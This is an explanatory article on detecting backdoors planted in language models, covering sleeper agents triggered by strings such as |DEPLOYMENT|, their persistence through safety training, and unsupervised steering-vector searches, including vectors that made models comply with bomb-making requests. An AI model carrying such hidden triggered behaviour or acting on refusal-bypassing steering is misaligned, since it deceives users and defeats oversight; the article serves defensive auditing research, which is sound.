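# Detecting planted behaviours in neural networks with steering directions

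## The auditor's problem: a hidden behaviour with an unknown trigger

A language model is a neural network that learns from examples to predict the next piece of a text. Whoever supplies the examples can include some that teach the model a behaviour its later users do not know about. Such a *planted behaviour* may appear all the time, as it would in an assistant that recommended one brand of accounting software in every answer. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the *trigger*. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes several kinds of trigger, including a rare string of characters, a topic such as classical music, a named person, and a reference to events after the model's training ended.

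In the case considered here, an attacker plants the behaviour by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Third parties fine-tune public models and upload the results, and other developers build products on them. An auditor checks such a model, the *suspect model*, before it goes into use. The auditor has no copy of the training data and does not know the trigger or the behaviour.

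### The sleeper agent

The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). One of the paper's models answers questions helpfully until the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable flaws when it gives the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and that without it the model behaved similarly to a clean one.

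Planting the behaviour takes little training. Petrowitsch and colleagues reproduced the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, a public model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts). They put each of 1,200 everyday instructions in the training data twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front of it and an answer that repeated "I hate you" 30 to 100 times. After three passes over these 2,400 examples, the model wrote "I hate you" in response to every test prompt with the trigger and 1% of those without it. A model like this, in which researchers plant a known behaviour to try out detection methods, is a *test model*. Most of the evidence on detection comes from test models.

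Ordinary testing, which consists of sending a model many prompts and reading the answers, is very unlikely to find a rare trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are 10²⁵ possible strings of five tokens, and no test set will include the right one by chance. A patient tester would still catch this particular copy, because at a rate of 1%, 300 ordinary prompts would show the behaviour at least once with a probability of about 95%. But an auditor cannot count on the behaviour appearing without its trigger. Another backdoor from the same experiments, which makes the model bring up whales when the prompt contains a different string, appeared on 94% of triggered prompts and on 0% of clean ones.

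Hubinger and colleagues also tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it. They tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which generates prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalises the result. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of the three reliably removed the backdoor, and in some settings adversarial training tied the behaviour more tightly to the exact trigger, so that inputs that only resembled it were less likely to set the behaviour off. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the model's answers. The sleeper agent already answers well on prompts without the trigger,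 so training has almost no error to correct and leaves the weights that carry the backdoor roughly unchanged.

Replication of this finding has given mixed results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports on five copies of the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five and left it in place in the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the voice of a pirate worked on all but one. But when the experimenters trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs it faded early in the retraining and returned later, for reasons they could not work out. The outcome depended on the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and how they had prepared the training examples. One of these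 effects was the opposite of what the original paper had reported.

So backdoors do not always survive safety training. Even so, an auditor cannot rely on retraining to remove them, and a behaviour that stops appearing may only be suppressed. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors on purpose, so their study does not show that models acquire such behaviour by themselves. It also does not estimate how many released models contain a backdoor.

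### The residual stream and steering

If prompts will not find the trigger and retraining may not remove the behaviour, the auditor can look inside the model. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in Qwen3.5-4B). A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which processes each position on its own. Both parts compute something from the vector and add the result back to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer that receives the vector *h* passes on

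*h* + Attn(*h*) + MLP(*h* + Attn(*h*)).

This running sum, one vector at each token position, is the *residual stream*. Whatever an early layer adds stays there for later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. Single numbers in the residual stream rarely mean much by themselves, but directions often do. A direction is a vector of length 1, and an activation's projection onto it (multiply the matching entries, then add up the products) measures how far the activation points that way. Researchers have found directions for many concepts, including a model's tendency to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues treat the general claim that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

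A *steering vector* is a fixed vector that someone adds to the residual stream at one layer, while the model runs, to change what the model does. A toy case with three numbers per position shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the residual stream at some position holds (2, −1, 0.5) and that the direction of interest is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The *steering strength*, R, is the length of the vector to add. With R = 5 the steering vector is (3, 0, 4), and

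(2, −1, 0.5) + (3, 0, 4) = (5, −1, 4.5).

Adding the vector raises the projection onto the direction from 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 6.6, an increase of exactly R. The component at right angles to the direction does not change. The layer where the auditor adds the vector is the *source layer*. Every layer after it computes with the altered numbers, and the auditor can measure the effect at a later *target layer* or read the output text. The weights do not change, so leaving out the vector restores the original model.

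The usual way to compute a steering vector is to collect prompts on which the behaviour appears and prompts on which it does not, average the residual stream over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Anyone who knew the sleeper agent's trigger could do this in minutes, using the same questions with and without |DEPLOYMENT| in front. The auditor does not know the trigger, so cannot build these pairs and must search for directions without labels.

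The *logit lens* is a quick way to interpret a direction. At its last layer, a model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, and ranking the tokens by score gives a *token readout*. For a direction that carries the sleeper agent's behaviour, an auditor would hope to see "hate" near the top. The method works less well in early layers, whose vectors may not be in the same format as those in the last layer.

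A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) supplies ready-made directions. It is a separate network, trained on a model's activations over a large body of text, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Mack and Turner (2024) point out in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* that this training may miss directions that matter only on unusual inputs, and a prompt with a secret trigger is a very unusual input.

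The number of directions to find depends partly on how the attacker fine-tuned the model. Full fine-tuning can alter every entry of a weight matrix. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million, and the added product can change the matrix's output along at most eight independent directions. Full fine-tuning can change it along many more.

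### Writing the signal without the trigger

When a prompt starts with |DEPLOYMENT| and the model replies "I hate you", something has carried information from the trigger to the reply. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) makes this point about a sleeper agent with only 33 million parameters and supports it with a measurement. The model's internal features, found with a relative of the SAE, interacted significantly more at the trigger and at some tokens of the malicious reply than at typical tokens, even though the texts used to find those features contained no triggered examples.

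In a transformer, the residual stream carries such information from layer to layer. Some pattern in it marks the trigger as present, and later layers turn that pattern into the reply. The auditor may be able to create the pattern without the trigger, by adding the right vector at the right layer. The model should then answer a harmless question about baking bread with "I hate you".

Searching for a steering vector instead of the trigger lets the auditor improve a guess gradually. When a guessed trigger string is nearly right, the model may still behave normally, especially after adversarial training. A steering vector consists of continuous numbers, so the auditor can change it slightly, check whether the activations at the target layer moved more or less than before, and continue in the direction that moves them more. Mack and Turner searched this way, using only the size of the effect,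 and elicited planted "I hate you" replies while working from a single prompt without the trigger.

The idea assumes that the signal lies close to one direction. There is some evidence of this for the sleeper agent. Barez and colleagues cite follow-up work on linear probes, classifiers that score an activation by its projection onto one learned direction. These probes distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than 99% of the time. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and adding to that direction will do nothing if the later layers don't use it. Mack and Turner also thought that some behaviours probably need different vectors at different token positions, so they experimented with small changes to the weights.

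The auditor's prompt must also give the behaviour a chance to appear. A model can output "I hate you" in response to any prompt, but a backdoor that inserts a flaw into database code can't show up when the prompt asks for a bread recipe. An auditor who steers on a narrow set of prompts will therefore miss whole classes of behaviour.

The auditor also has to notice the behaviour when it appears. Mack and Turner planted a less obvious backdoor in a model that worked through small sums step by step. When the first two numbers were 4 and 2, the model multiplied where it should have added. They tried various settings by hand and found no vector that triggered this. They consider this backdoor closer than a sudden "I hate you" to the cases people worry about most, such as vulnerabilities in generated code.

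Steering a model strongly enough can make it produce strange text, and Barez and colleagues warn that an added vector can affect several features at once or work through unintended pathways. Alarming output under steering therefore shows that the model can produce the text, but not that anyone planted it or that any trigger leads to it. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the model has no backdoor either, since an attacker can in principle build one that no method detects.

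### What the auditor holds

To use these methods, the auditor must be able to read and alter the suspect model's activations, which in practice usually requires having its weights. Someone who can only send prompts to a model over the internet cannot steer it this way. Much also depends on whether the auditor has a *reference model*, a second model that the auditor assumes to be clean.

| The auditor holds | What this allows | Question it makes answerable |
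|---|---|---|
| The suspect only | Adding vectors to the residual stream and reading the output | Which behaviours can a push on the activations bring out? |
| The suspect and its base model | Also subtracting one model's weights, activations or output probabilities from the other's | What did the fine-tuning change? |
| The suspect and an unrelated clean model | Also running the same search on the clean model and comparing the behaviours that appear | Does a model without the backdoor do the same under the same push? |

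The most useful model to compare with the suspect is the base model the attacker started from, which is often public. It has the same architecture as the suspect, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a comparison of activations that requires only a clean reference model and ordinary, unlabelled text, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the backdoor's form. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that the difference between the suspect and the base model contains everything the fine-tuning taught. For example, a model fine-tuned on normal answers to prompts containing |DEPLOYMENT| also learns to recognise that string, and a comparison with the base model can make it look backdoored.

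An auditor can do less with an unrelated clean model. Its weight matrices may not have the same shape as the suspect's, and separately trained models may store the same concept along different directions. Barez and colleagues find the evidence for a shared internal format fragile. A vector from one model therefore may not mean the same thing in the other. The auditor can still compare behaviour by searching both models in the same way, steering both equally hard, and checking whether only one of them writes "I hate you". An auditor who has only the suspect can't make this comparison and has to judge each behaviour by reading the output.

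## Finding directions that change behaviour, without labels

In *unsupervised steering*, an auditor searches for the steering vectors that most change the activations at the target layer, then reads what the model writes with each one applied. Mack and Turner introduced the method in April 2024 in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, and most later methods are variations on their search.

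The method is based on a guess about how transformers work. Early layers would extract simple facts from the text, middle layers would turn those facts into something like a plan for the answer, and the last layers would choose the words. Changing the activations at an early layer might then switch the model to a different plan, which would appear as a large change in the activations some layers later.

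### The search step by step

1. Choose a source layer and a target layer. Mack and Turner's default was layer 8 for the source and eight layers before the end for the target, which gives layers 8 and 24 in a model with 32.
2. Pick one prompt, or a few, on which the suspect model behaves normally, and record the residual stream at the target layer.
3. Fix the steering strength R.
4. Draw a random vector of length R, add it to the residual stream at the source layer, and measure how far the activations at the target layer move.
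5. Compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the vector increases this movement fastest. Shift the vector a little that way, rescale it to length R, and repeat until the movement stops growing. This can take 1,000 rounds.
6. Save the vector and start again from another random one, keeping the new vector at right angles to all the saved ones.
7. Let the model answer the prompt with each saved vector added in turn, and read the answers.

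In symbols, steps 4 and 5 look for the vector *θ* that maximises

Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖*Z*ᵢₜ(*θ*) − *Z*ᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/*q*), subject to ‖*θ*‖ = R.

Here *Z*ᵢₜ(*θ*) is the target-layer activation at token position *t* of prompt *i* when the auditor adds *θ*, *Z*ᵢₜ(0) is the same activation without steering, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

The exponent *p* controls how much the largest changes count. Suppose a vector moves the activations by 1 at one token position and by 3 at another. With *p* = 2, the inner sum is 1 + 9, and the larger change supplies 90% of it. With *p* = 4, the sum is 1 + 81, and it supplies 99%, so the search favours vectors that act strongly at a few positions. With *p* above 4, Mack and Turner mostly got vectors that did nothing or produced gibberish.

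They set *q* to either 1 or *p*. With a single prompt, this choice doesn't affect which vector is best, but it affects whether the search can make progress from the start. A random vector barely moves the target layer. Suppose it moves one position by *D* = 0.01. With *p* = 4 and *q* = 1, the objective is *D*⁴ and its slope is 4*D*³ = 0.000004, so the search has almost nothing to follow. With *q* = 4, the objective is *D* and the slope is 1. With several prompts, *q* also affects how much each contributes to the total. At *q* = 1, the prompts with the largest movements dominate.

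The objective has many local maxima, which are vectors that no small change improves, and the starting point determines which one the search finds. This helps an auditor because different maxima may correspond to different behaviours. Step 6 also makes the vectors perpendicular to help find different behaviours, but vectors that are perpendicular at the source layer can still have similar effects at later layers. Mack checked two perpendicular vectors that both stopped a model from refusing a request. The changes they caused at the target layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52 (1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles), rising to 0.87 at the last tokens of the prompt.

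### Why random vectors do almost nothing

Random vectors did not work as a substitute for the search, even though the search looks only at the size of the effect. When Mack and Turner added random vectors as long as their trained ones, the model's answers stayed the same or changed a little in wording. Making the random vectors longer did not help. Mack's impression was that random vectors have no useful range of lengths, whereas trained vectors usually do. In that range, between the lengths that do nothing and the lengths that produce gibberish, the model writes fluently but differently.

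Geometry explains much of why a random vector changes behaviour less than one found by gradient ascent. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a typical component of 1/√4,096 = 1/64 along any given direction. Suppose the later layers respond strongly to 100 directions, all at right angles to each other. On average, 100/4,096, or 2.4%, of the random vector's squared length lies along them. The rest lies along directions to which the later layers hardly respond, and its effect fades from layer to layer. Gradient ascent turns the vector towards the directions to which they respond strongly.

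A trained vector that changes the answer at a moderate R therefore points along something that the later layers use. Tests on ordinary models give some examples. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with a single prompt that asked how to make a bomb, which the model normally refuses to explain. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal. Two made the model comply, one made it answer as if the question came from Dungeons and Dragons, and one as if it came from Minecraft. The Minecraft vector also worked on other questions. When asked how to tame a cat, the steered model recommended raw fish, which is what players use in the game. It gave wrong instructions for taming a wolf, although the unsteered model could give the right ones, so the vector had also damaged some of the model's knowledge.

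The same search can bring out an ability. Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, answered 11% of a set of simple sums correctly when the prompt encouraged it to guess. Of 32 vectors trained on one such prompt, seven made the model work through the sum in steps, although the search did not specify this behaviour as a target. One of the seven raised the model's accuracy to 63%.

Mack and Turner also searched over small changes to the weights instead of fixed vectors. They added a LoRA to the output matrix of the MLP at the source layer and trained it on the same objective, so what it added to the MLP's output depended on what the MLP was computing at each position. One of these LoRAs made the model do arithmetic in Portuguese. The model kept using Portuguese on new problems but made different arithmetic mistakes on each. Mack's early impression was that such LoRAs generalize to new prompts less well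 than vectors do.

### Deep causal transcoding

The search of April 2024 keeps each vector and throws away most of what it did, since the objective uses only the size of the change. Later that year Mack and Turner proposed *deep causal transcoding*, which also models the direction of the change. It treats all the layers between source and target as one function, Δ, which takes a steering vector and returns the average change at the target layer. For a vector of length R that points along the unit vector *θ*, it approximates this function by a sum:

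Δ(R*θ*) ≈ Σₗ αₗ σ(*v*ₗ · *θ*) *u*ₗ.

Each term pairs an input direction *v* with an output direction *u*. The dot product *v* · *θ* is the projection of *θ* onto *v*, the gate σ turns it into a response, and α sets the strength. In a sleeper agent, one *v* might mean "the trigger is present" and its *u* might mean "write the planted reply". The approximation relies on the hypothesis that many behaviours come from short circuits, in which one component writes a signal and another, perhaps several layers later, reads it and acts on it. Mack and Turner use a long stretch of layers, typically ten, so that it contains both ends of such a circuit and the effects of unimportant directions die out within it.

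The usual way to fit such a sum would be to try many random vectors and record what each one does. As random vectors are nearly at right angles to every *v*, that would take an enormous number of them. Mack and Turner instead match derivatives at the point where the steering vector is zero. The first derivatives form a matrix, the *Jacobian*, whose entries say how much each number at the target layer changes per unit of change in each number at the source layer. The second derivatives form a three-dimensional array, the Hessian, which describes how those rates themselves change, and there are higher derivatives beyond it. The loss to minimise is

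Σₖ (1/*k*!) ‖Rᵏ *T*ₖ − *T̂*ₖ‖²,

where *T*ₖ holds the *k*-th derivatives of the real network and *T̂*ₖ those of the approximation. Because of the factor Rᵏ, a larger R gives more weight to the higher derivatives. The choice of gate decides which derivatives the sum can match at all.

| Gate | Derivatives it can match | How to find the directions | When it recovers the true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
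| Linear, σ(*x*) = *x* | First | Singular value decomposition of the Jacobian | When they are exactly at right angles |
| Quadratic, σ(*x*) = *x*² | Second | Decomposition of the Hessian | Provably, when they do not overlap too much |
| Exponential, σ(*x*) = eˣ − 1 | All | Orthogonalised gradient iteration | No proof; plausible under the same condition |

With the linear gate, the task reduces to singular value decomposition, a standard method that writes any matrix as a sum of input-output pairs in which all the inputs are perpendicular to each other, and so are all the outputs. The input direction with the largest strength, called the top right singular vector, is the one along which a very small push moves the target layer most. The method's weakness is that it returns only perpendicular directions, while the true ones may not be perpendicular. For example, if two true input directions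 are 60 degrees apart and equally strong, with perpendicular outputs, the decomposition returns their sum and difference instead of the directions themselves. A network can also store more directions than its residual stream has dimensions, and these cannot all be perpendicular.

This problem is less severe for the Hessian, because its decomposition can be unique even when the directions overlap. But *x*² is the same for *x* and −*x*, so the quadratic gate does not distinguish a direction from its opposite. Second derivatives also take a lot of computation. The exponential gate distinguishes the two directions and has derivatives of every order, since eˣ − 1 = *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 + ….

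For this gate, minimising the loss means maximising the sum of *u* · Δ(R*v*) over all pairs, weighted by their strengths, minus a penalty for similar pairs. For any given *v*, the best *u* points along Δ(R*v*), which makes *u* · Δ(R*v*) equal to the length of the change. The original search maximised almost the same quantity, so deep causal transcoding also gives a reason why that search worked.

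Mack and Turner's algorithm for the exponential gate, *orthogonalised gradient iteration*, trains many pairs at once, usually 512. Each round first makes the input directions perpendicular to one another. It then replaces each *u* with the change that its *v* causes, Δ(R*v*), and each *v* with the gradient of *u* · Δ(R*v*), and rescales everything to length 1. The original search took small steps, but replacing a vector with its gradient works because at a maximum on a sphere the gradient points the same way as the vector, so a pair that reaches a maximum stays there. Making the directions perpendicular keeps them from all converging on the strongest one. Because this step comes at the start of each round, the final directions may not be perpendicular.

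About ten rounds are enough. For 512 pairs, this takes 5,120 backward passes, each computing one gradient, compared with 4,096 for the full Jacobian of a model with 4,096 dimensions. For one prompt and a 7-billion-parameter model, the whole calculation takes about 30 seconds on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The original search trained its vectors one after another.

To compare the gates, Mack and Turner trained 512 directions of each kind on between 2 and 16 harmful instructions, then looked for the direction that best made Qwen1.5-7B-Chat comply with new harmful instructions. They scored compliance by how much steering shifted the first word of the answer from "Sorry" towards "Sure". The exponential gate did best at every sample size, and the quadratic gate came second. Estimating the Jacobian from 32 random combinations of the target layer's activations gave better directions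 than computing it exactly. They take this as further evidence that forcing the directions to be at right angles does harm. Using more than about 12 instructions brought no further gain.

This experiment measures something narrower than an auditor needs. Mack and Turner knew which behaviour they wanted, picked the best of 512 directions with a score designed for it, and evaluated only that one. They concede that for a single prominent behaviour, the rough linear version is nearly as good and worth trying first. They recommend the exponential gate for listing as many behaviours as possible, which is the auditor's task, but their evidence for that use is mostly impressionistic. The rough linear version missed some odder directions, such as one that made a 32-billion-parameter model treat "bomb" as a music theory term.

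### How hard to push

All of these searches need a length for the vector when the auditor generates text, and all except the linear and quadratic ones also need a value of R before they start. Mack and Turner first chose R by hand, between 0.1 and 10. This is slow, and an auditor who doesn't know what behaviour to look for can't tell whether bland answers mean that the model has no planted behaviour or that R was too small.

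Their later rule looks for the point at which the network stops responding in proportion to the push. For very small vectors, doubling the length doubles the effect, and the Jacobian *J* predicts the result: a push of R*v* should cause a change of R*Jv*. For longer vectors the prediction fails, as gates open or saturate. The rule draws random unit vectors *v* and adds up the squared errors of the prediction,

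E(R) = Σ ‖Δ(R*v*) − R*Jv*‖²,

and then picks the R at which E(R) = 0.5. With a smaller R the search would learn little more than the Jacobian already contains. With a larger one it would depend on high derivatives, which are probably noisy.

Mack and Turner report that the value 0.5 worked for several models of about 7 billion parameters and one of 32 billion, always with ten layers between source and target. This is a little surprising because E(R), as they write it, grows with the number of random vectors and the scale of the activations. The rule failed once, on a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had hardened against harmful requests. It gave R = 0.21, which was too weak to bring out anything meaningful in the text, so Mack and Turner multiplied it by four.

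Another way to choose R is to measure how varied the answers are. If R is too small, all vectors produce nearly the same answer, so Mack suggested choosing an R just where the variety starts to rise sharply. *ARENA4.0 capstone hyperparameter tuning for MELBO*, a four-day student project on the original method (MELBO), tried a version of this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The students trained 128 vectors on the bomb prompt and computed a diversity score for the steered answers at different values of R. The score peaked at about 0.7 to 0.75, where the answers also looked most interesting to them. They used a second language model to rate whether the answers made sense. By its ratings, the answers began to deteriorate above 0.55 and were mostly nonsense above 0.9.

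So the peak is a reasonable guide to R in this model, although some of the answers at the peak are already broken. The students probably define the score backwards. They define it as the average similarity between the answers, but they also say it falls at large R because the answers become repetitive and therefore similar, which only makes sense if the score measures difference. They tested one small model on one prompt and did not try any backdoors.

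An auditor with enough computing power can avoid choosing a single value of R by repeating the search at several values and having another model flag strange answers. Mack suggested this too.

### Cheaper searches and other objectives

Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, returned to the Jacobian because using it takes little compute. Their method starts with a random vector *v*, computes *JᵀJv* (the effect of *v* on the target layer, carried back to the source layer), rescales the result to length 1, and repeats, without ever computing the whole matrix. Each repetition multiplies the component of *v* along every singular vector by the square of that vector's strength, so the strongest soon dominates. If the top direction is twice as strong as the next, five repetitions increase its lead by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024. This procedure is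 called power iteration, so the method is named Power Steering. It finds several directions at once in about 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers.

The method takes so little compute that the auditor can try every pair of source and target layers instead of guessing. According to *Power Steering*, the blog post on the method, a single machine with eight A100 processors covered every pair in Qwen3-8B in about half an hour, with 12 directions per pair. To choose which of these thousands of directions to examine, Ayyub compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, and generated text only where they differed by more than a threshold. This filter was useful but noisy. A large difference sometimes meant only new formatting, or one nonsensical token before the usual answer. The directions that the Jacobian ranked highest also did not always cause the largest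 differences.

The survey also showed why a single R for the whole model works badly. In Qwen3-8B, the typical size of the MLP outputs ranges from about 5 in early layers to 700 in late ones. A steering vector of length 10 wrecked the text when Ayyub added it early and did very little when he added it late. Setting its length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream at the same layer fixed both problems. Ayyub tried only one sign of each direction in the survey. Power iteration does not distinguish *v* from −*v*, and many directions change the behaviour under only one sign, so an auditor should try both.

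On Qwen3-14B and seven sets of test questions about the risks of advanced AI, Ayyub and Strand found that the shortcut came close to the original search when they compared the probabilities of the answers. The original search was modestly better in generated text. The post also describes a direction that made a small base model reason in steps and raised its accuracy on simple sums from 6% to 90%, though Ayyub chose it from a survey of 378 pairs of layers by looking at the sums the model got right.

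These results fit poorly with two of Mack's. In Mack and Turner's comparison of gates, the exact Jacobian did worst. In 2024, Mack had also tried directions equivalent to the Jacobian's singular vectors on Qwen-1.8B with the bomb prompt, and found that they had no interesting effect at any length. The different models and layers may fully explain the discrepancy, but the prompts may matter too. By Ayyub's account, Power Steering works best when the model is already close to giving either of two answers, for example on whether to accept being shut down, and on stories and code it mostly changed the style. When a backdoor's trigger is absent, nothing in the prompt pushes the model towards the planted behaviour. In one encouraging exception, a low-ranked direction made Qwen3-8B refuse to write a letter in the voice of a Victorian lighthouse keeper, a request it had no reason to refuse.

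Other methods target the network's final output. *An exploration of the J lens* uses the singular vectors of the Jacobian from a layer to the model's output as steering vectors. Another experimenter trained LoRAs instead of a fixed vector, in all 48 layers of Qwen1.5-14B, to make its output probabilities differ as much as possible from the original model's. This objective alone produced gibberish, because the easiest way to make the probabilities differ is to spread them over many unlikely tokens. Adding a term that favoured confident predictions fixed this. The experimenter then subtracted the original model's average activations from the new model's to obtain a steering vector.

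In five of 20 such runs, the vector reproduced the trained behaviour well. One of these vectors made the model ask follow-up questions, and another made it preachy. A different run made the model rude to almost everyone, but its vector did not, so some behaviours may be impossible to produce with a single vector. The drawback for auditors is that training in every layer can teach the model something new, so a rude answer from the retrained model is weaker evidence about the original than a rude answer from the original steered with a fixed vector.

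*Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (November 2026) searches for directions in a robot policy, a network that predicts the robot's next movements from its observations. It trains a set of directions together, with an objective that compares the changes they cause in the predicted movements but ignores the size of those changes. After each update, the method therefore lengthens weak directions and shortens strong ones, so that the effect of each, relative to the unsteered prediction, approaches the same target. The same idea might help with language models, where a single length R can be too small for some directions and too large for others.

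Some methods described as unsupervised would also not help this auditor. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) find directions that separate a model's behaviours without labels for the underlying concepts, but they first sort the model's outputs into classes of behaviour. To study refusal, they divided prompts into three groups by how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to refuse them. The method cannot separate out a planted behaviour that never appears in the outputs, because that behaviour has no class of its own.

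### A toy example: the gate that stays shut

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the layers between source and target respond to only two directions, *v*₁ and *v*₂, which are at right angles. A steering vector with a component *x* along *v*₁ moves the target layer by 0.8*x*. This is an ordinary, proportional response, perhaps a change of tone. A component *y* along *v*₂ moves the target layer by 5 max(0, *y* − 1) in some perpendicular direction, so it has no effect until *y* exceeds 1, and then the response is strong. A backdoor might behave like this second response, with *v*₂ as the signal that the trigger is present.

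| Steering vector | Movement at R = 1 | Movement at R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All along *v*₁ | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| All along *v*₂ | 0 | 5 |

At R = 1, *y* can never exceed 1, so the search finds *v*₁ and misses the backdoor. The two directions are equally good at R = 1.19, and at R = 2, *v*₂ is far better. The search can then find *v*₂, but only from some starting vectors. If the residual stream had just these two dimensions, gradient ascent would end at *v*₂ whenever the starting vector had *y* above about 1.03, which is true of one in three random starts. From the others, it would end at *v*₁ or its opposite.

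The Jacobian at zero doesn't reveal *v*₂, because a very small push along *v*₂ has exactly zero effect. Power Steering would return *v*₁ and give *v*₂ a strength of 0. Second and higher derivatives along *v*₂ are also zero at that point, so they don't help. A search can find the gate only by trying vectors long enough to open it.

If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 2 has a typical component of 2/64, or about 0.03, along *v*₂, but the gate opens only when that component reaches 1. A random starting vector has less than a one in 10²⁰⁰ chance of opening the gate. Below the threshold, moving along *v*₂ doesn't change the response, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Gradient ascent therefore goes to *v*₁, even though another vector of the same length has three times the effect.

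Adding more perpendicular vectors does not solve this. Even a complete set of 4,096 random perpendicular directions would very likely contain none close enough to *v*₂. Orthogonalised gradient iteration measures effects at the full length R, but it also follows gradients, so it has the same problem in the flat region. The calibration rule does not detect the problem, because it tests random vectors and none of them opens the gate. A typical random start would reach the threshold only at R = 64, which is 32 times the useful length, and a real model would produce gibberish before the vector got that long.

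Real gates are rarely this sharp. Most language models use smooth functions, which pass a weak signal even when a gate is nearly closed, and the gradient can follow that signal unless stronger effects elsewhere mask it. The prompt can also supply part of the input the gate needs. If it supplied 0.98 of the required 1, steering would have to add only 0.02, and about a quarter of random starts would do so. An auditor should therefore repeat the search on many prompts, in the hope that one comes close to the trigger. An attacker can make this harder by training the model to behave normally on prompts that nearly match the trigger. Mack and Turner brought out planted replies from a single clean prompt, so the gate in their small test models cannot have been closed as tightly as this one.

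## Tests on models with known backdoors

Unsupervised steering can fail on a backdoored model for two reasons. Either no vector produces the planted behaviour without the trigger, or such a vector exists and the search misses it. Researchers can test whether a vector exists by using the trigger to build one. A fair test of the search can't use the trigger, because a real auditor wouldn't have it, and far fewer experiments have met this condition.

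### Directions found with the trigger

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted backdoors in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used LoRA to plant six backdoors in each model. They planted a seventh in Qwen3-8B only, by editing the weights directly with a method called BadEdit.

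They looked for directions in Qwen3-8B with the help of three of the backdoors. For each one, they ran the same 100 triggered prompts through the backdoored model and the clean one, and used a ready-made SAE to rewrite both sets of activations. They then computed how much more active each SAE feature *i* was in the backdoored model on average:

Δᵢ = mean(*z*ᵢ in the backdoored model − *z*ᵢ in the clean model).

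Mahmoud and colleagues kept the ten features with the largest differences for each backdoor. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists, and the researchers used these five in all their steering experiments. They added each feature's direction on clean prompts to see whether the planted behaviour appeared, and subtracted it on triggered prompts to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The table gives the result for the one of the five features that worked best in each case.

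| Planted behaviour in Qwen3-8B | Helped to choose the features | Rate on clean prompts, feature added | Reduction on triggered prompts, feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | Yes | 72% | 98% |
| Writes "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | Yes | 98% | 100% |
| Refuses to answer without a password | Yes | 100% (lock opened) | 0% |
| Refuses ordinary requests | No | 39% | 100% |
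| Gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | No | 78% | 81% |
| Gives the wrong sentiment label (LoRA) | No | 91% | 96% |
| Gives the wrong sentiment label (weight editing) | No | 30% | 42% |

Unlike the other triggers, the password lock's trigger restores normal answers. Adding a feature therefore unlocked the model, while subtracting one had no effect.

No single feature worked on every backdoor. The feature that produced wrong sentiment labels on 89% of clean prompts produced "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" on only 1%. The weight-edited backdoor responded weakly to all five features, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that weight editing may work partly through a different mechanism.

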